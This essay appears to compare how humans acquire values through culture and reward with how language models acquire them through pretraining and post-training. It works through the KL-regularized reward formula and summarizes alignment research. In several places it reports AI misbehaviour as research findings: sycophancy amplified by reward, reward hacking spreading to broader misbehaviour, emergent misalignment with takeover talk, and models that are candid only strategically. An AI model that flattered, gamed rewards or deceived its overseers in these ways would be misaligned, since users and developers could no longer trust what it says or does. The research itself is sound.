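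Genes can also affect values indirectly. A reader of one of Byrnes's essays gave the example of someone who is genetically small and weak. Aggressive people and rough games are more dangerous for him, so he has more reason to learn to fear them. A twin study would show that his caution was heritable, even if his reward circuitry were the same as everyone else's.

### Why parents have less influence than they might expect

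Byrnes accepts that genes strongly influence personality and that ordinary differences in parenting have little lasting effect. He also believes that people's goals and preferences develop through reinforcement learning during their lives. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that this view of learning naturally leads to his view of genes and parenting, although someone once told him that the two were obviously incompatible.

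The two beliefs seem to conflict only if people stop learning when they grow up, and Byrnes thinks people mostly keep learning. A boy learns whatever behavior feels best around his parents and, separately, whatever feels best around his friends. As an adult he moves to another city, changes jobs and falls in love, and so tries many ways of living, including some his parents hid from him or made unpleasant. He gradually settles into the ones that suit his reward circuitry, which is partly inherited. On this view, parents can have a real effect on a child that fades once the child leaves home, much as Hatemi and colleagues found for political attitudes.

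Byrnes allows for exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias. His evidence for continued learning includes large changes of opinion among adults, such as the many Americans who once opposed gay marriage and later accepted it. Dolan (2024), in *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, describes research that also supports this. In that research, genes and environment both helped keep people's ideology stable, but changes in it came largely from the environment. Byrnes also cites the twin findings themselves as evidence that adults keep learning, so explaining those findings doesn't independently support his account.

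Byrnes thinks the other mistake is to assume that parents control a child's rewards. They can't see her thoughts. If she enjoys thinking something defiant, she is rewarded immediately, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Her parents praise her perhaps a few times a day, sometimes when she has just done something bad that they didn't notice, and their praise may not please her. Byrnes made up the numbers to illustrate the imbalance, and he admits that nobody yet knows what kind of innate circuit would make defiance enjoyable.

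This works better for some values than for others. A child who enjoys defiance is inclined to resist lessons in obedience, but her innate reward circuitry probably doesn't favor beef over pork. Her parents also buy the food and can see what she eats. If Byrnes is right, families should have their most lasting influence on questions where a child's own reward circuitry favors no particular answer. This would fit Pope's view of which religion people follow, and might help explain why the woman from the observant family still refuses bacon.

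Her aversion can also persist by keeping her from the experiences that would correct it. An adult who keeps learning will lose a preference only if she has such experiences, and a woman who feels sick at the smell of bacon never finds out whether she would enjoy the taste. One reader made the more general point to Byrnes that there are far more ways to live than anyone can try in a lifetime, so early experience can have lasting effects by determining which ones a person explores.

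### Whether weak parental effects count against culture

Twin studies count against one version of the cultural account, in which people differ mainly because their parents taught them different things. Hatemi's *Intersection of behavioral genetics and political science* describes a landmark 1986 study of 50 social attitudes among more than 4,500 pairs of Australian and British twins. The study found little evidence that parents passed these attitudes on culturally. So *d*, Bisin and Verdier's symbol for the chance that parents pass on a trait directly, may be small for many attitudes.

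Adoption studies find more parental influence than twin studies do. *It Runs in the Family* examined which Swedish adoptees ran for political office and found strong effects of the parents who raised them. The paper calls this hard to reconcile with twin studies of political participation, which find almost no effect of the shared environment. Some of the conflict may come from how the two methods express their results. If adoptees score 0.2 standard deviations higher on some trait for every standard deviation by which their adoptive mother is above average, most people would call that a noticeable influence. But it accounts for only 0.2², or 4%, of the variation between adoptees, and a twin study could easily miss it. Running for office also depends on contacts and know-how, so a politician's adopted daughter may follow her into politics without sharing her values.

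Data on adoptees can also help separate genetic from cultural inheritance. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* discusses a 1979 model that allows for both. If parents pass on culture at the same rate as genes, the two can't be distinguished in the model without data from separated families.

Even if parents had no lasting effect, most of what cultural evolution researchers want to explain would remain. Children also learn from friends, teachers and strangers. These influences count towards *E* when they differ between twins in the same home. The influence of friends the twins share counts towards *C*, even if the parents had nothing to do with it. Influences that everyone in a society shares don't appear in the results.

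The reason is in the formula for a correlation, which uses only each person's distance from the average. Suppose three pairs of twins score (2, 3), (4, 4) and (6, 8) for disapproval of eating pork. Then a new norm spreads through the whole country and raises everyone's score by 5, giving (7, 8), (9, 9) and (11, 13). The averages rise by 5 as well, so every twin is exactly as far from the average as before:

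(*x* + 5) − (*x̄* + 5) = *x* − *x̄*

The correlation is therefore unchanged, and so are *A*, *C* and *E*. Culture has changed what every person in the country values, but a twin study would give the same result before and after the norm spread.

The same norm becomes visible if only some of the people have it. Take the earlier example, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.25, and suppose that two villages each produce those figures. In both, the scores have a variance of 1. But one village has a norm that makes its average 2 points higher. When researchers combine equal numbers of twins from each village, everyone is on average 1 point further from the overall mean in the same direction as their twin. This adds 1 to the variance and 1 to the covariance between twins:

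*I* = (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725

*F* = (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625

The genetic share is now 20% and the shared environment's is 52.5%, although nobody's genes, upbringing or opinions have changed. Most twin studies sample a single country, often one where people grew up with similar schools, laws and television. They are likely to find little influence of the shared environment partly because they leave out the people whose surroundings differed most.

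### How culture changes heritability

In *Cultural evolution of genetic heritability*, Muthukrishna, Spicer and Uchiyama (2021) combine behaviour genetics with cultural evolution to explain why heritability differs between societies and over a lifetime. They argue that heritability depends on how quickly new practices appear and spread, how far people divide into cultural groups, and how much a society tolerates unusual behaviour.

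Suppose that in one country, genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance to how much people value learning, and differences in schooling and family contribute 6. Heritability is 4/10, or 40%. The country then gives every child much the same schooling, which reduces the environmental part to 2. Heritability rises to 4/6, or about 67%, though the genetic part is still 4. A cultural change caused the increase, but a reader who saw only the two percentages might conclude that culture had become less important.

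Custom can also hide genetic differences. In a village that forbids alcohol, inherited differences in how much people would enjoy drinking barely affect how much they drink. If the village drops the ban, those differences start to affect behavior. Something similar could happen when young people leave home and their parents stop enforcing the rules. This offers a cultural explanation for the rise in heritability that Byrnes attributes to continued learning from reward. The two explanations are compatible, since a rule that keeps young people from drinking also keeps them from learning how rewarding they find it.

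The article drew 29 published commentaries. *The evolutionary dance between culture, genes, and everything in between* (2022) was sympathetic and agreed that measuring culture better could reveal genetic effects that are now hard to see. Several others questioned whether heritability was worth measuring. One was titled "Measuring heritability: Why bother?", and another described changes in heritability as unpredictable and of limited use. The article gives these critics some support, because if heritability depends on the state of a culture at one moment, a precise estimate from Germany in 2019 may not apply to Nigeria, or to Germany in 2050. But this objection is weaker when heritability is used only to detect some genetic influence, which is all that the dispute between Miller and Pope required.

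Other critics thought that the article's idea of culture was too vague and that it neglected social structure. The vagueness makes the article's predictions hard to test. To predict whether heritability should rise or fall, researchers would need to measure how much people's cultural surroundings vary, but "culture" could mean the language a family speaks, the school it can afford or the foods it avoids.

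Xue and co-authors (2022) proposed that cultural adaptation is taking over from genetic adaptation in the long run and reducing heritability in the process. In the schooling example, culture increases heritability instead. Both effects could occur, for different traits. A new practice makes people's surroundings more varied while only some of them have adopted it, which lowers heritability, and more uniform once everyone has, which raises it.

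## How the two accounts carry over to gradient descent

AI developers can train one network design on two collections of text, or give two copies of a model different rewards, and compare the results. This is much closer to raising the same child twice, once in an observant family and once in a secular one, than the twin studies that researchers must rely on for humans. But we can't learn anything about the two accounts from these comparisons until we know which part of a model's training corresponds to culture and which to the brain's reward circuitry.

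One could match the two accounts to the two stages of training. Pretraining resembles cultural transmission, because the model learns to predict text written by people who already hold norms. Post-training with rewards resembles reward circuitry, because a signal strengthens whatever produced the better answers. In the notation used earlier, the text is *D*, the reward is *R*, gradient descent is *L*, and the tendencies the model ends up with are *V*.

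Prediction corresponds only loosely to cultural transmission, and post-training only loosely to reward learning. Much of what a child learns by prediction, such as where a dropped cup will land, has little to do with culture. Developers often begin post-training by having the model imitate good answers, which is more like teaching than reward.

### Pope's version

Pope compares the learning processes rather than the stages. In his AXRP interview, he said that brains and language models both get most of their abilities from prediction, and that a relatively small amount of reinforcement steers those abilities in useful directions. He counted this in favor of shard theory, since engineers had arrived at much the same method that the theory attributes to the brain.

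He also described two ways people have values, which fit the two processes well. If you ask people how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they think of firefighters, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, though that would also get her out. So one way to have human values is to think mostly of decent plans. The other is to prefer some plans to others after thinking of them. A model could get the first from pretraining, because people write about rescues in which the mother lives, and the second from reward.

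Pope views reinforcement learning as a form of sampling. In theory, training a model on rewards gives the same result as sampling answers from the pretrained model on the condition that they earn a high reward. On this view, reward mostly selects among answers that learning to predict has already made possible.

He expects human values to be fairly easy to learn, even from quite different data. His evidence is that blind people's moral values barely differ from sighted people's, although blind people miss much of the usual sensory input. But a blind child has much the same innate rewards as a sighted one and hears the same norms from the same kind of family. The comparison shows that values can form without one of the senses, but a language model also lacks hunger, pain and parents.

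### Why a person who observes a norm still needs a motive

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that pretraining differs crucially from human learning because it turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next word in a training passage is "no", gradient descent makes the model more likely to predict "no" in that context. A language model writes by outputting the words it predicts, so it also becomes more likely to write "no" there.

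In a person, predicting and acting are separate. When the girl predicts that her father will say "we don't eat that", her brain anticipates a sound. To say it herself, she has to send commands to her larynx, and no simple mechanism translates the prediction into those commands. This is why Byrnes holds that people imitate only when they want to. For example, someone is less likely to try skateboarding if an enemy takes it up.

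Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer with no social instincts would learn that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds Ahmed being there. She would join it only if she already wanted ice cream. Most people would also feel something about Ahmed, such as pity or scorn, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives.

If he is right, pretraining skips the step that accounts of internalisation struggle most to explain. To explain why people want what their group prescribes, Gintis posited a gene and Byrnes posited Approval Reward. A pretrained model can continue a rabbi's sermon against pork without either. But it can continue a chef's praise of bacon just as easily, so it has learned how people who follow the norm behave without becoming attached to the norm. Post-training has to make one of these behaviours the default.

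The gap between people and models may be somewhat smaller than Byrnes suggests. In Najar and colleagues' experiments, watching a skilled player seemed to directly raise the value participants placed on a symbol, though they already wanted to win points.

Byrnes estimates that 99% of models' competent behaviour comes from imitating people. To illustrate, he guesses that a model's chance of writing a correct proof of something difficult is 1 in 10⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after training in which a program checks the answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the total increase. But a user would mostly notice the rise from 0.1% to 30%, which comes entirely from post-training. Similarly, a motive that is possible but rare after pretraining could become common after a little reward.

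A reader of Byrnes's later essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) objected that reinforcement makes up a growing share of training. Byrnes had already acknowledged that his rule of thumb might stop being true for this reason. He thinks that would be bad news, because he attributes most of current models' decent behaviour to imitation.

### Who chooses the reward, and when it arrives

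Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's view that the brain consists of a learning system and a mostly hardwired steering system, which sets the goals and reward signals. Evolution produced the steering system and parents can't edit it, whereas a company chooses its model's rewards and can change them for the next version.

Companies often get these rewards from people. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. It then scores the answers of the model being trained. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that many choices shape these scores, including whom a company hires, what it pays them and what guidelines it gives them. Most such studies at the time recruited annotators from the United States, or from there and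 Southeast Asia. In two of them, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

Annotators' judgements reflect their own norms, so they are more like a father's approval than the taste of sugar. Culture therefore reaches the model through the reward as well as the training text. An automatic checker that tests whether a program runs is closer to an innate circuit, because it is simple and reacts to the same thing every time.

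A reward based on what an observer notices may also teach something different from what human approval teaches. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. He expects this to produce a desire to be noticed following the rules. Approval Reward differs because it also responds to a person's own thoughts. Byrnes thinks language models show some of the same behaviour, but only because they imitate people who have this drive.

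Reward also comes later for a language model than for a baby. A baby tastes juice before she knows any words, and her wants affect where she looks and what she learns next. A language model has usually finished pretraining on text about honesty, flattery and pork before its first reward, and it did not influence the choice of that text. Reward may work quickly because it can attach to concepts the model already has, but the text has determined what those concepts are.

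Pope pointed out that developers can bring the two stages closer together by scoring the pretraining text and marking each passage as good or bad. The model learns to predict both kinds, and developers later use the "good" marker to get good behaviour. Pope called this essentially reinforcement learning throughout pretraining and said it was closer to how the brain learns. The resemblance is only partial, because the model still learns to produce bad passages when it sees the "bad" marker.

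A model's lack of a body also matters. A model can learn from text that the smell of bacon nauseates some people, and describe the feeling convincingly, but it has no body to react to the smell. The woman who finds pork disgusting and the man who wants it but abstains have different bodily reactions to it, whereas a model can write both characters without having either reaction. Byrnes adds that AI systems don't grow up "with a human body at human speed in a human society", so even a faithful copy of a human drive might work differently in them.

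People also had to create their culture, whereas a pretrained model learns from one that already exists. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of models in a virtual world for thousands of years. To make progress, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, and he expects the influence of the original human text to fade as they did so. The reader who had raised the growing share of reinforcement replied that a good enough imitator might bring human social instincts to the invention of new ideas. Nobody has run such an experiment, but it shows that the comparison with culture depends on where the text comes from. Once models learn mainly from one another's output, their *D* will contain the *V* of earlier models.

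### How text and reward combine

One common form of reward training keeps the model close to its starting point, which makes it possible to calculate how the two influences combine. Let *y* be a possible answer, *r*(*y*) its reward, π₀(*y*) the probability that the starting model gives it, and π(*y*) the probability after training. (In the models of norm internalisation, π was a material payoff.) Developers look for the π that maximises:

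average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Korbak and colleagues show that without this penalty, the best solution is to give only the highest-scoring answer.

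At the best π, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that *r*(*y*) − β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the formula for the trained model, π*:

π*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

The sign ∝ means the probabilities must still be scaled to add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

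Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem. The starting model flatters 10% of the time and is candid 90%, and flattery earns one more unit of reward than candour. If β = 0.5, the weight on flattery grows by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.39. Flattery then has a weight of 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739 against 0.9 for candour, so its share is 0.739/1.639, or about 45%. If β = 0.25, the factor is exp(4), or about 54.6, and flattery's share rises to about 86%.

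The answer to which source of values wins therefore depends on β, although the text and the reward are the same in both cases. Taking logarithms makes this easier to see:

log(odds of flattery after) = log(odds before) + (reward gap)/β

The text contributes log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, to the log-odds of flattery. The reward adds 2 in the first case, which leaves flattery slightly less common than the other answer, and 4 in the second, which makes it more common. If different text had left flattery at 1%, adding 4 would raise it only to about 36%.

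GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the same point more generally. The reward, the starting model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the result. They give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, a reward advantage of only 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, and the text hardly matters. At β = 10, an extra unit of reward would raise flattery only from 10% to about 11%.

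Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to study language models' tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They find that the size of the change in this tendency depends on the reward gap and on how undecided the starting model is. If the model almost always corrects a particular mistake, there is little sycophancy for reward to amplify. They trace the reward gap to annotators who favour answers that agree with the user, a bias that reaches the model through the reward.

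Average rewards can also mislead. Suppose every candid answer earns 0.5, while nine in ten flattering answers earn 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, earns 2. Flattery earns only 0.2 on average, and under weak training (β = 2) its share of answers falls slightly, from 10% to about 9%. Under stronger training (β = 0.25), its share rises to about 82%, nearly all of it the charming kind. A developer who tested only weak training would wrongly expect stronger training to reduce flattery.

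The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The starting model still matters when training stops early, but β no longer measures exactly how much.

### When several motives earn the same reward

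The starting model matters most when rewards can't tell two things apart. For any two answers *a* and *b*, the formula gives:

π*(*a*)/π*(*b*) = [π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*)] · exp([*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)]/β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is exp(0) = 1, so training leaves the ratio unchanged whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a defect because they want models to give varied answers, and an unusual answer stays rare even when it earns the same reward as a common one.

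Byrnes applies similar reasoning to motives. Suppose that in 30% of cases a starting model behaves like someone who is candid out of concern for the user, in 10% like someone who is candid only because a rater might check, and in 60% like a flatterer. Raters then give candour one more unit of reward than flattery, with β = 0.25. Flattery falls to about 3%, while sincere candour rises to 73% and strategic candour to 24%. Training has more than doubled the share of strategic candour, although the raters never preferred it to sincere candour. The ratio of sincere to strategic candour is still three to one, as it was in the starting model.

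This is why Byrnes credits pretraining for models that seem nice. In human writing, a person who behaves kindly usually isn't hiding a plan to betray someone, so the starting ratio of sincere to strategic motives is favourable. Training on task success could make it less favourable, because a strategic model might take shortcuts that a sincere one would refuse, and the two would then earn different rewards.

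The formula applies less directly to motives than to answers, because a model doesn't output motives with known probabilities, and several motives could contribute to one answer. Some motives may also be easier for gradient descent to strengthen than others. Pope argues that gradient descent favours simple rules, and that "always be honest" is simpler than being honest only when a human might catch a lie. Filan replied that "do whatever humans rate highly" could be just as simple. On that description, real honesty is the more complicated rule, because the model has to notice when the raters are wrong. Neither description is obviously right, so the argument from simplicity doesn't show which motive training would favour.

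A child's upbringing is ambiguous in the same way. The girl may refuse ham because she thinks eating it is wrong or because her father is in the room, and he sees the same behavior either way. Her reward circuitry might reward the two motives differently if it responds to her thoughts, as Byrnes proposes. Otherwise, whether she eats ham in a foreign city depends on something other than the rewards she got at her father's table.

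### Predictions that separate the accounts

Developers could pretrain two models on different text and then give both the same rewards. If values come mainly from the rewards, the models should become more alike as post-training continues, at least in the situations it covers. If values come mainly from the text, the differences should last. The formula's prediction falls between these two. If new text doubles the starting rate of flattery from 10% to 20%, the final rate rises from 45% to 65% when β = 0.5, but only from 86% to 93% when β = 0.25. In situations the rewards don't cover, the text's effect should survive in full. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding text about well-behaved AI had an effect that post-training weakened but did not remove.

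Two copies of one pretrained model have learned from the same text, but they should behave differently if they get different rewards. Both accounts allow for this, but they disagree about what else should change. Suppose developers reward one copy for refusing to give recipes that contain pork. Shard theory predicts that the refusals will spread to similar situations, such as requests for beef recipes or restaurant recommendations. If reward instead selects among characters the model has learned from text, the model should also pick up whatever accompanies such refusals in human writing. It might start to mention the Sabbath or halal butchers, although nobody rewarded it for either and neither has much in common with a recipe.

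Suppose developers reward two copies of a model for identical flattering answers. One copy gets no explanation, while the other's instructions say that the user is an actor rehearsing a scene. If reward strengthens only the act, both copies should flatter ordinary users equally afterwards. Pope and Turner would expect the second copy to flatter them less, because reward strengthens the thoughts behind an act, and those would differ between the two situations. A cultural account leads to the same prediction, because people write about acting and deceiving as different things. It also fits the finding that people use praise to communicate. For example, a father who praises his daughter for refusing ham can tell her whether he is praising her for avoiding spoiled food or forbidden food.

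Developers could separate these two explanations by using an invented term, "blicket session". They would add documents to each copy's pretraining, describing blicket sessions as harmless rehearsals for one copy and as tricks played on trusting people for the other. They would then tell both copies that the conversation is a blicket session, and keep the instructions, answers and rewards identical. If only the second copy later deceived ordinary users, the documents would have to be the cause. A shard theorist could accept this result, because the thoughts that reward strengthens come from the model's picture of the world, but would have to grant that what the model learned from the reward depended on what it had read.

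## What experiments on language models show

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether the effects of pretraining text survive post-training. They trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text, which includes many stories and articles about dangerous machines. The second was trained on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs behaving well.

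The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
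| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is better evidence, because the researchers had written thousands of documents about each scenario in the other column. In the right-hand column, training on documents about well-behaved AIs still cut the share of bad choices from 40% to 6%.

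The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, using about two million example conversations to imitate and pairs of better and worse answers. They repeated the first group of scenarios, this time adding an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, and the model trained only on ordinary text chose it 34% of the time. On the log-odds scale used earlier, the gap between these two models was about 2.1 before post-training and 1.65 after it. The added instruction makes this comparison rough, but most of the effect of the text about well-behaved AIs seems to have survived.

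Before post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made more bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text, but afterwards it made fewer. This reversal is harder to explain, because if post-training had added the same amount to every model's log-odds, their order would not have changed. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

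### Reading in the first person

The invented documents described what other AIs did. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead inserted short first-person comments, in the voice of the assistant they wanted, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. They wrote each comment to assess the passage against a written list of values. One model with 3 billion weights trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another trained on them only in the final stage. Both then learned to imitate assistant answers in a similar reflective style.

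The model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky action in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than the model that started on them late. The late-start model did no better than a model never trained on them. The early-start model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favoured learning and creativity. Among smaller models with less pretraining, starting early made a difference of only about 4 points.

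This seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, in which adding documents only at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as spreading them throughout. After post-training, models given the documents only at the end made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models given them throughout. The tests may explain the difference. Tice and colleagues wrote documents about scenarios closely resembling those in their test, whereas Minder and colleagues never trained their models on the dilemmas they used. Late training may be enough to teach a model what to do in a particular kind of case, while changing its priorities more broadly takes longer. Minder and colleagues also found that adding comments late was enough to make models better at resisting attempts to trick them into helping with something harmful, a behavior that post-training taught more directly.

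Two of their other results bear on whether pretraining makes a model adopt the norms described in its training text. When the researchers wrote the comments in the third person, a small model followed the list of values hardly better than one trained without comments. The improvement on the dilemmas also depended on post-training answers that resembled the comments. The model learned a character with certain values from the comments, but post-training had to connect the assistant to that character.

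Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they post-trained only by imitation and didn't test whether rewards could install a new value.

### How opinions change during post-training

The rewards themselves can carry traces of pretraining, because a reward model is usually built from a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every item in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and had learned from the same preferences, but the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom"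 and the one built on Gemma to versions of "Love".

Across all ten, the Llama group tended to favour words about individual achievement and the Gemma group words about relationships. The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Largely overcoming the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers or more. Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the other two after that much training.

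Pretraining can therefore influence a model both through the model's own starting tendencies and through the reward model that scores its answers. The study doesn't show which part of pretraining is responsible, because Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as in training data. One-word answers are also a narrow measure of values.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of Llama and Qwen models through the stages of post-training. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. When a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers about immigration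 rose by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of that stage. Training it on Alpaca, a set of model-written examples, instead raised its share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points.

Developers usually choose these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but the examples also express stances on immigration. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, probably because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides, and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Models trained on the datasets picked up these stances along with the skill, as people do when they copy a great hunter's prayers along with his technique.

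The next stage, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, barely changed the models' opinions. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a pair seldom took different sides and differed mainly in length, tone and style, so the result does not show that rewards have little power over values. If answers on both sides of a question earn the same reward, the formula for combining text and reward predicts that training will not change the balance between them.

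To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against it, and trained models to prefer one side. The results depended on the algorithm. PPO, which penalises movement away from the starting model, changed support for immigration by no more than 2 points in the main experiment, though a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. DPO, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive. It moved the model only part of the way towards a side that the model had rarely taken before. Training on preferences can therefore change a model's stated opinions, but only if the preferred and rejected answers express different opinions, and the model's starting point still limits how far it moves.

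### When examples fit two motives

Examples of an action often don't show the reason for it. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had two models read documents that explained the same cheese preferences by different values, then gave both models identical examples of those preferences. Each model generalised to the value it had read about, favouring matching items and political opinions even in areas far from cheese, such as art and transport. The identical examples couldn't have caused this difference.

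Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how robust this effect is. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. An AI with the Coin motive hires the cheapest crew. An AI with the Charter motive ignores price and applies a set of fairness rules, such as favouring the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, they trained some models on 190 million tokens, or word fragments, about AIs that followed the Charter, and others on the same amount about AIs that maximised profit.

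The researchers then trained the models to imitate 8,192 example decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. They tested their largest model, with about 110 billion weights, on cases where the motives conflicted. The version given text about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version given text about profit chose profit 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, those rates fell to 13% and 46% respectively.

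The girl from the observant family could have an upbringing like this. If her family's dinners nearly always satisfy both the law and her appetite, she can't learn from them which to put first. She might learn more about that from a few occasions when the two conflict than from thousands of dinners, and perhaps more than from years of lessons about the law.

Training with rewards weakened the influence of reading even when the cases remained ambiguous. In a different model, reading about the Charter raised the rate of Charter choices by 34 points after imitation, but by only 8 after training with rewards. The formula implies that equal rewards should have preserved the model's original leaning, but gradient descent may have strengthened the profit motive faster because finding the cheapest crew is simpler than applying several rules in order. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened.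 When the researchers let the models reason in writing, the model that had read about the Charter sometimes quoted it but then hired the cheapest crew.

Most of these results come from a single training run in each condition, and choosing imaginary crews is much simpler than most tasks people give an AI. Baines and colleagues also point out that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used. But they cite OpenAI researchers who similarly found in March 2026 that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when models were then trained for reasoning.

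### What an action implies about the actor

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds would also write that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

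Habits spreading to similar situations cannot easily explain these results, since a question about American states is not much like a question about birds. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose instead that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AIs, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend predicting what a model will learn from an example by asking what sort of character would respond that way. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses outdated bird names probably lives in an earlier era.

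These results resemble the prediction that a model that learned to refuse pork recipes might also start to mention the Sabbath. But these models were trained by imitation, so the results don't show that rewards would have the same effect.

The persona account also predicts that the context of an action changes what a model learns from it. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, the model didn't become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in a school play.

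Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern in a 2025 study of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it properly. Models that learned to do this began to misbehave more broadly. Telling the models that the hacks were permitted reduced the broader misbehaviour.

Shard theorists would expect this too, since permission presumably changes the model's thoughts when it hacks. The blicket experiment, which varies only what a model has read, would help to separate the explanations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) came close to this experiment by training a Llama model with 70 billion weights on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The documents did not stop reward hacking from leading to broader misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues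 also found that documents about well-behaved AIs did not stop narrow bad training from having broad effects.

In 2026, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues had more success with a method that teaches a model invented words during midtraining. Baines and colleagues report that the reading influenced which traits spread from later training, though the results depended on training settings and cues in the context.

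What a model has read may change what it learns from reward only if the model recalls it when acting. An instruction is always in the model's context, and an invented word can prompt the model to recall what it has read about that word, but an ordinary coding task might not do the same for those 56,000 documents. This explanation would fit shard theory's emphasis on the thoughts behind an action. Alternatively, the documents may never have changed what the model believed about reward hacking, in which case their failure would be little evidence for or against either account.

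### Characters from text or aims from reward

Turner's group had already looked for shards in a network that wasn't trained on text. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a small network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes by rewarding it for reaching the cheese. During training, they always put the cheese near the top-right corner.

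Turner's group recorded the network's internal activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and calculated the difference. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity as it ran made it ignore the cheese. The same difference worked in another maze, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. The group also compared the network's activity in a maze that had a path to the extreme top-right corner with its activity in one that did not. Adding that difference made the network head for the corner more strongly.

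Reward had therefore produced at least two goals, which depended on the situation and which the researchers could adjust separately. We would expect this from shard theory, though this learner was very simple. The pull towards the corner also shows how rewarding one thing can create an attraction to whatever usually accompanies it.

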